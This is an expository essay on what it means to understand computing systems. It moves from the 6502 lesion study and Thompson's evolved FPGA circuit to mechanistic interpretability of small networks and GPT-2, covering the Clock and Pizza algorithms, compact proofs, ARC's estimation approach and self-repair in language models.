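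NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that a damaged chip either runs or crashes, whereas damage to a brain usually changes behaviour in subtler ways. This is a fair criticism of the crude pass-or-fail test, but it doesn't show that brain lesions are easier to interpret. In one experiment the article describes, researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae. After they destroyed an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

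Another objection is that single transistors are the wrong thing to damage. Jonas and Kording grant that knocking out something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might separate functions better, but they consider locating a function only the earliest step toward understanding it. An older parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), illustrates their point. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she still has no idea how the card works.

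The strongest objection is that the study used its tools too passively. NeuWrite West proposes setting the voltages on a single transistor and watching what it does, then doing the same with a few transistors to learn the gates, then with an adder, and so on up. This would probably work on a 6502. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that their lesions would have meant far more if they had also controlled which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect any. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise says that the study had all the data it could need but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs.

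There is now good evidence that someone with such a theory can find a chip's parts. For years, engineers have had programs that find modules in unlabelled wiring. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 the physical layout of a small chip design of about 1,900 gates, with all internal names removed. The model worked out the wiring, correcting a mistake along the way, and ran simulations. It then identified the main operations, including a search for the largest value and a running sum of exponentials. Its rewritten design matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 clock cycles. The whole process took less than ten minutes. The model could choose its own inputs, and it already knew a good deal about what chips tend to contain.

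### Complete data and understanding

Jonas and Kording considered several standards for understanding a system. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested in 2002 that people understand a thing when they can fix it. By a stricter standard, they must be able to describe a part so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. For the processor, Jonas and Kording wanted an account of how small circuit elements produce computation. Engineers have such an account, since they can name every module, point to its area on the silicon, and say how its outputs depend on its inputs.

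Prediction alone can't be the standard for understanding, because the simulator already predicts everything the chip will do, and someone could run any program on it without learning that the chip has an adder. The definition that Sharkey and colleagues give for neural networks avoids this problem. Under it, people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to the 6502 study, requires a summary that is both faithful and economical. The simulator is faithful but not economical, because it contains thousands of transistors.

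Practical success can mislead too, because an auditor can find planted faults while hardly looking at how the system works inside. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol audit a chip design containing eight planted defects against a specification of what the design should do. Under one set of instructions, GPT-6.1-sol spent 33% of its actions examining the circuit's structure. Under shorter instructions, which described the circuit as a black box, it spent 2%, and mostly compared the circuit's behaviour with a model it had written from the specification. It passed six of nine runs with the first instructions and three of five with the second, which is too few runs to rule out a modest difference.

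### A circuit found by search

The 6502 had identifiable parts because people had designed them. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes a chip circuit that nobody designed. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can each perform various simple logical functions. A computer sets the functions and connections by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. Describing a circuit there took 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell.

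The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock and count its ticks during each wave of the tone. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. The chip's cells are far too fast to be obviously useful as timers. Each passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal could pass through all 100 cells once in less than half a microsecond, whereas one wave lasts 100 microseconds at 10 kHz and 1,000 microseconds at 1 kHz.

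Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

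where k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal constants, chosen so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of the current strings, and higher-scoring strings were likelier to be parents. The program usually made an offspring by joining pieces of two parents, and it flipped 2.7 bits per string on average. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 strings took about two weeks.

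None of the initial random circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer, and by about generation 4,100 he could see no remaining faults. Circuits were scored only on their output, so they gained nothing by being divided into modules or by using their cells as logic gates. The cells are transistor amplifiers that behave like logic gates only if the designer gives them time to settle at 0 or 1, and the evolved circuits could also use their other behavior.

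### Cells with no path to the output

To find the working parts, Thompson first discarded everything that had no path to the output, which removed about half the cells and wires. He then had a program pick a cell at random, fix its output at 0 or 1, and leave it fixed if the circuit performed no worse. By repeating this, the program built up the largest set of cells that could be fixed together without harming performance. Only 32 of the 100 cells were left unfixed.

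Like any ablation study, the procedure could miss parts whose individual effects were small. Some cells in one corner had so little influence that the program detected no harm from fixing any one of them, but fixing them all caused obvious harm. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope himself for minutes at a time to catch the occasional stray pulse.

Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output, yet holding their values constant made the circuit perform worse. The effect was usually small, such as a slight delay, but in one case the circuit failed badly, even though none of the cell's neighbours used the value Thompson had fixed. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. Unlike the wiring diagram of the 6502, which was complete enough to run the chip in simulation, the diagram of Thompson's circuit left out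 connections the circuit relied on.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. With the chip's case at 31.2°C, it gave a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 below 1.6 kHz. These limits shifted with temperature. At 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer quite steady, and neither was the output for the 1 kHz tone at 23.5°C. The circuit had worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that occurred during the search. When Thompson loaded it onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of search there restored perfect performance.

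These failures suggest that such a search can use anything that stays the same throughout its tests. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and voltages.

### How far a later analysis got

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much more thorough analysis. They measured signals inside the circuit, monitored its power use, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips, and examined its ancestors. They divided the circuit into three parts, A, B and C, and found that it judges a tone by how long each wave stays high:

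1. The input goes high. Within about 20 nanoseconds the feedback loops in A and B stop, and every gate in them settles at a fixed value. C just holds the current output.
2. For the rest of the high period, which lasts 50 microseconds for the faster tone and 500 for the slower one, nothing measurable happens.
3. The input goes low, and A begins to oscillate. How it starts depends on how long the input was high.
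4. Within 200 nanoseconds B and C turn this difference into the correct output, which C then holds.

Thompson and Layzell understood the last step well and could reproduce it in simulation. They found that the mysterious cells lie on or beside the paths from A to B and C, where they slightly alter critical delays.

They could not explain the second step, in which the circuit somehow measures time while all of it is static. They found no activity in power use or in the internal signals they could observe, and a detector for very short pulses found none. Neither the full simulation nor the version built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. Their best guess was that some stray store of electric charge, not shown in any diagram, slowly fills or drains while the input is high, but they could not confirm it.

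The analysis is a partial success by the four conditions. The circuit has parts with describable functions, even though the search did not require any. But the rebuilt version showed that the parts behave differently elsewhere, so combining their descriptions does not predict the behavior of the whole. The unexplained part is small and easy to locate, but it is the timing, which the circuit needs to do its job. Even without a full explanation, Thompson and Layzell could settle their main practical worry, that the circuit might start malfunctioning after running normally for a long time. They concluded that this is very unlikely because the loops return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high.

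### Designed parts and searched-for behaviour

Thompson explained why human designs look so different. Nobody could design a chip by solving the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once, so designers break the system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. The 6502's clock is one such restriction. It gives the gates time to settle between steps, so an engineer can think about 0s and 1s and ignore the voltages in between. The 6502 meets the conditions for decomposition largely because its designers also needed to break it into parts.

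A search that tests finished circuits doesn't need design rules. In *Explorations in design space* (1999), Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum proposed that conventional methods explore only restricted parts of the space of possible circuits, and that evolutionary search can go beyond them. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes how Jon Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator and got a circuit that picked up radio waves from a nearby computer. They also found that even circuits that kept to the rules were often very hard to analyze.

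A trained neural network resembles Thompson's circuit in its origin, since its training loss also scores only the output. It is more like the 6502 in that its weights and the rules for using them fully determine what it computes, so an investigator can copy it exactly without worrying about stray charge or changes in temperature. One neuron can influence another only through connections that the investigator can read. This removes the obstacle that stopped Thompson and Layzell, but as the 6502 study showed, even a complete record of the connections is not enough to identify the parts.

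## A small network explained completely

For a few small trained networks, researchers have used a complete record of the weights to explain how those weights work together. In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

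The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 weights. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign, gives a score to each possible answer, 0 through 112, and outputs the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to get nearly all the others right.

### Addition by rotation

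A person might add the numbers digit by digit and then subtract 113 if necessary. The network's method is more like moving around a clock face, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock because full turns don't count. Sharkey and colleagues mention that researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

Let p be the modulus, and place the numbers around a circle so that counting from 0 to p takes k full turns. The number k is called the frequency. The network then works as follows:

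1. It represents a by the coordinates of its point on the circle, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. It does this for several values of k.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum. Writing x for 2πka/p and y for 2πkb/p, they use the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, the last weights rotate the result back by c, which gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This equals 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.
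4. The score for c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies.

With p = 7 the scores are easy to work out by hand. Take 3 + 5, which is 8, or 1 modulo 7:

| Possible answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. With p = 113, a single frequency would give the right answer 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

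### Checks on the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found evidence of the algorithm throughout the weights and activations. If the network uses this algorithm, the weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores should depend on only ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. These ten patterns reproduce the weights with an error of under 0.55%. The formula in step 4, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores that the network can produce. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output.

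They then changed the network to see whether these parts do the work:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the neurons' outputs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten patterns | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten patterns. Removing everything else instead halves its original loss. This is much better evidence than a lesion that stops a game from starting, because the experimenters predicted which parts would matter and which would not. It also shows that the explanation isn't an exact copy of the network, since the explanation performs slightly better. The leftover activity slightly worsens the network's performance, and 79 neurons don't fit the simple description well.

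The explanation also accounts for grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy during training. The network soon learned its training examples but failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. The jump would look like emergent behaviour to anyone watching only the accuracy. Nanda and colleagues instead tracked two quantities based on the algorithm: the loss when they kept only the five frequencies in the scores, and the loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies.

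Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorized its examples without using the five frequencies. Between then and pass 9,400, removing those frequencies hurt its performance more and more, although the test loss barely changed. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, then removed the memorized answers, and the test accuracy jumped. The new mechanism had been forming for thousands of passes before it affected the accuracy. However, Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to find out which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

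### The clock and the pizza

Another network can learn the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In an ordinary transformer they found the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. It has to multiply sines by cosines, and attention can do this because a head multiplies what it copies from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens. When Zhong and colleagues fixed all the attention weights at the same value, the network learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

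The Pizza also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the direction of that line. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU neurons can easily produce those. The score for c at frequency k is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

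The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For p = 7, these pairs all have the answer 1, but the right answer gets different scores:

| Pair | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
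| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The pair 2 + 6 is weak at frequency 1 and strong at frequency 2, so using several circles can make up for the pairs on which one circle is weak. In the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues got 33% accuracy when they kept one circle and 91% when they kept three. With a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

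Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, so an examiner who saw only the answers could not tell them apart. Small design choices decide which kind training produces. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that, as it increased, training switched sharply from producing Pizza networks to producing Clock networks. The switching point depended on the network's width. Some networks may combine the two methods.

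Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task had arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In others the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what those networks do. Their test for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may use methods similar to the Clock or the Pizza. Even so, an explanation of one network would often not have applied to another.

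Whether these count as different algorithms depends partly on the level of detail at which they are compared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work to operations other than addition, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) seeks one abstract procedure underlying the different circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still lists as an open question whether researchers should expect a single correct explanation or accept several.

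A network can also look inexplicable because investigators have described it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from listing the numbers in their usual order. If the numbers are written as powers of the same base, they can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers listed by exponent, the network's neurons fell into clean groups by frequency, as they do for addition, so the network had met the first condition.

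### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablations show how a network behaves when experimenters replace its unexplained parts with a convenient value, such as zero. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a harder test by using an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure, assuming that whatever the explanation left out takes its worst possible value. These proofs guarantee a minimum share of right answers, whereas the proofs about ordinary software guarantee the absence of a fault.

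The networks had about 8,300 weights, with one attention head and no neurons. Each read four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The head does this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 gets about 53% of the attention, and if it is 10, 8, 8, 8, the 10 gets about 80%.

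Anyone can prove the accuracy of such a network without understanding it, by running all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation earns its keep if it makes the proof shorter. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks, and measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. These are averages for four of the strategies:

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
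|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the pattern in the attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The three paths determine where the head attends, what it copies, and what passes around it. Using them makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The even shorter proofs guarantee much less, although the networks are just as accurate. One reason is that these proofs combine worst cases found separately for each path. One path's worst case may require the last number to be 5 while another's requires it to be 60, which is impossible for any real input. The proofs in the last two rows differ in how well they avoid such impossible combinations.

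The other reason is the part of the weights that looked like noise. In the table of how strongly each number attends to each other number, the main pattern is that larger numbers get more attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The remainder is tiny, but the table is a product of several matrices, and each of those has a remainder too. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with its main pattern and calculated an upper limit on the combined effect of the remainders. They did not know how the remainders interact, so they had to assume that the remainders reinforce one another as much as possible. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

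For example, 32 errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to a total of about 0.06. If all the signs agree, the total is 0.32, more than five times as large. After three such sums in a row, the worst case is about 180 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay below the worst case.

A proof therefore measures the fourth condition, how much remains unexplained, more rigorously than an ablation does. Proofs can also help compare explanations. Among networks with proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger where the simple attention rule was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly recommends compact proofs as a general test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. But a guarantee can be weak either because the explanation is bad or because worst-case reasoning is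 too pessimistic, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

### Explanations judged by their estimates

One response is to seek good estimates instead of guarantees. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) favour this approach for theories of training, preferring accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) applied the idea to nearly the same task that Gross and colleagues studied, and sought a reasonable estimate of a network's accuracy instead of a proven minimum.

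The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has built its research around such estimates. It wants to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. On this view, an explanation is whatever makes the estimate accurate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it.

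ARC's reason is that sampling can't find very rare failures. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Finding one example would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each chance separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results. This is the same calculation as an AND gate in a fault tree, and it depends just as much on independence. An ARC researcher therefore argues that dividing a network into simple pieces is not enough; the pieces must also be unable to "conspire".

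ARC grades an explanation in two ways. An explanation passes the easier test if its estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The stricter test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence the explanation takes as given. If the total is no more than the number of bits training needed to select the weights, ARC considers the network fully understood.

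ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies both tests to networks of 8 to 1,408 weights. Many of these networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights and a list of two numbers, ARC checked 14 signs and sizes among the weights (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits), and found two near-equalities, each accurate to about one part in 2,048 (22 bits). From these 40 bits it deduced an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC believes it understands a network with 32 weights "more-or-less fully". It has not fully understood the next largest network it has studied closely, which has 432 weights.

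This larger network reads ten numbers one at a time, and part of it decomposes cleanly. Two of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far as the sum of their values. At each step, one neuron takes the previous sum, and the other takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the pair holds (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0), and the sums are 3, 5 and 5. Three more neurons build on this pair in understandable ways. Most of the other 11 are too densely connected to separate like this, and small errors in the approximations grow as the analysis moves to more complex neurons. ARC could design a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained one, but could not match most of the trained neurons to its own.

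So the largest fully explained network has about 227,000 weights by one standard and 32 by another. The task accounts for some of the difference, because modular addition repeats one pattern across all 113 numbers, so a few formulas can describe many weights. But Nanda and colleagues also ran their network to learn that the parts they hadn't explained were harmless, whereas ARC would want to deduce this from the weights. The distinction hardly matters in practice for a network with 12,769 possible inputs, because researchers can run them all, but nobody can run every possible input to a language model. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described networks with dozens to hundreds of weights as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

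ARC's approach has worked better on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers networks with random weights, including some with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 328,000 weights. The method tracks averages, variances and correlations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. At its best, it was as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways of estimating how often trained transformers produce a rare output. Methods that extrapolated from the activations beat plain random sampling but lost to importance sampling, which still runs the model, but on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely.

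Averages describe random weights well, as they do Leveson's gas. Training creates specific dependencies among the neurons, and ARC expects its estimates to need extra information about which of these to follow. It hopes to collect this information during training, as the structure forms, because every practical analysis of the finished weights could in principle fail to find it.

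## One circuit in GPT-2 and the trouble with switching parts off

Nobody has explained a whole language model as completely as the network that adds modulo 113. Researchers usually pick one behaviour instead and look for the circuit that produces it. The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. This language model has about 124 million weights and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

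The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule for finding it is to list the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the other name, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the model, probably because some other word can score higher than both names.

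### Tracing the circuit

Ablating a head changes what every later part receives from it, so an ablation can't show whether the head acts on the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised a more selective method, path patching, which changes only what one head sends to one destination:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, and on a copy with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"). The copy has no single right answer. Record what every head outputs in both runs.
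2. Choose a head and a destination, which can be the final scores or a later head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but let the destination receive the chosen head's output from the copy. The other heads on the way keep their original outputs.
4. Recalculate everything after the destination, and see how far Mary's lead over John has fallen.

They started from the final scores and found that only a few heads in the last layers affected them much directly. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and continued backward. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. On the example sentence, it works like this:

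1. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information from the record at "went".
3. At "to", where the model has to produce the next word, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and copy the information stored there.
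4. Also at "to", three name mover heads attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The information from the S-inhibition heads lowers their attention to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".
5. Two negative name mover heads do the opposite and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's mistakes less costly, by keeping it from being too confident.

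The seventh class consists of eight backup heads, which normally do not copy the right name to the output.

The S-inhibition heads mostly receive information about the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This reduced Mary's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the reduction was less than 8% as large. This is better evidence than an ablation because it shows what the heads contribute as well as that they matter.

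The circuit also led to a correct prediction about new sentences. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, also repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

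### Faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Mary's lead was then 87% of its size in the full model.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers left all the blocks of neurons running. Switching off every block after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads depend on parts that nobody has explained. A high score also doesn't show that the list of heads is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the negative name movers, came closer to the full model's lead than the 26 heads did. It leaves out heads known to affect the answer, but a circuit can still score well if the effects of its missing heads cancel out.

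### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they switched off all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but Mary's lead fell by only 5% because other heads had started copying the name.

A toy model with two heads shows why this is a problem. Head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer. Head B adds nothing while A is working, and adds 2 when A is off.

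| Switched off | A adds | B adds | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An experimenter who switched off one head at a time would conclude that A contributes 1 and B contributes nothing, and would expect to lose 1 by removing both, but the actual loss is 3. Disabling the 6502's transistors one at a time could not have revealed such a pair either.

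Head B follows the same rule throughout, so this toy model satisfies the second condition, just as Watt's valve does. Even so, removing a part does not necessarily measure its direct contribution. Head A's direct effect on the answer is 3, but removing A measures its total effect, which is only 1 because B responds to the removal.

The toy model also shows how to catch an incomplete circuit. A alone would pass the faithfulness test perfectly, since A gives 3 and so does the whole model. But if we remove A from both, the circuit gives 0 and the model gives 2. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it and the model stay close whichever of the circuit's parts they remove from both. There are about 67 million ways to switch off some of 26 heads, so they could test only a sample. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search program found sets with a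 gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole lead. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in no recognizable pattern. The circuit is therefore missing something substantial that nobody has identified.

### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with their output on a different prompt and compared the layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's top answer.

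For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. In the toy model, B restores two-thirds of what A contributed.

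Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain self-repair in general, though it might still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off single heads in several families of models running on ordinary text. Later parts of the model often compensated, but only partly on average. The amount also varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. On some words the later parts barely compensated, while on others the model did better without the head.

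Some of the repair comes from rescaling. Before calculating its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, 4 for the right answer and 3 for everything else. Its length is 5, so the right answer's score is 4/5, or 0.80. If we remove a head that supplied 1 of the 4, we might expect the score to fall to 3/5, or 0.60. But removing the head also shortens the stream to about 4.24, so the score falls only to about 0.71. Rescaling has offset more than half of the expected loss, even though no other head has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair.

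Rushing and Nanda also doubt that the backup heads in GPT-2 are spares. On more varied text, these heads sometimes copy names even with nothing switched off. They also start copying if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it. They suggest that both groups of heads respond to a sign that a name needs copying. The name movers come earlier, so they usually copy the name first and remove the sign. This explanation is incomplete, because some kinds of head, such as induction heads, do not seem to have substitutes.

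Rushing and Nanda think this does limited damage to the search for circuits, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and partial repair seldom hides them. A borderline head could still be wrongly included in a circuit or left out of it.

Newer models have a related complication even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer was undoing part of what the previous one had added. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. A feature found in one layer's output may therefore be partly gone a layer later. GPT-2 does not show this pattern,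 so it may be unusually easy to study in this respect.

### Many explanations of one network

Even perfect ablations would not guarantee a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network so small that they could list its possible explanations. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it had to output 1 when exactly one input was 1. Several arrangements of logic gates can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

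Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as Wang and colleagues had done. They tested every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, and 85 of them gave the right answers on their own. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

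They also worked in reverse, starting from the two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. To test a match, they gave those neurons the activations they would have on a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000.

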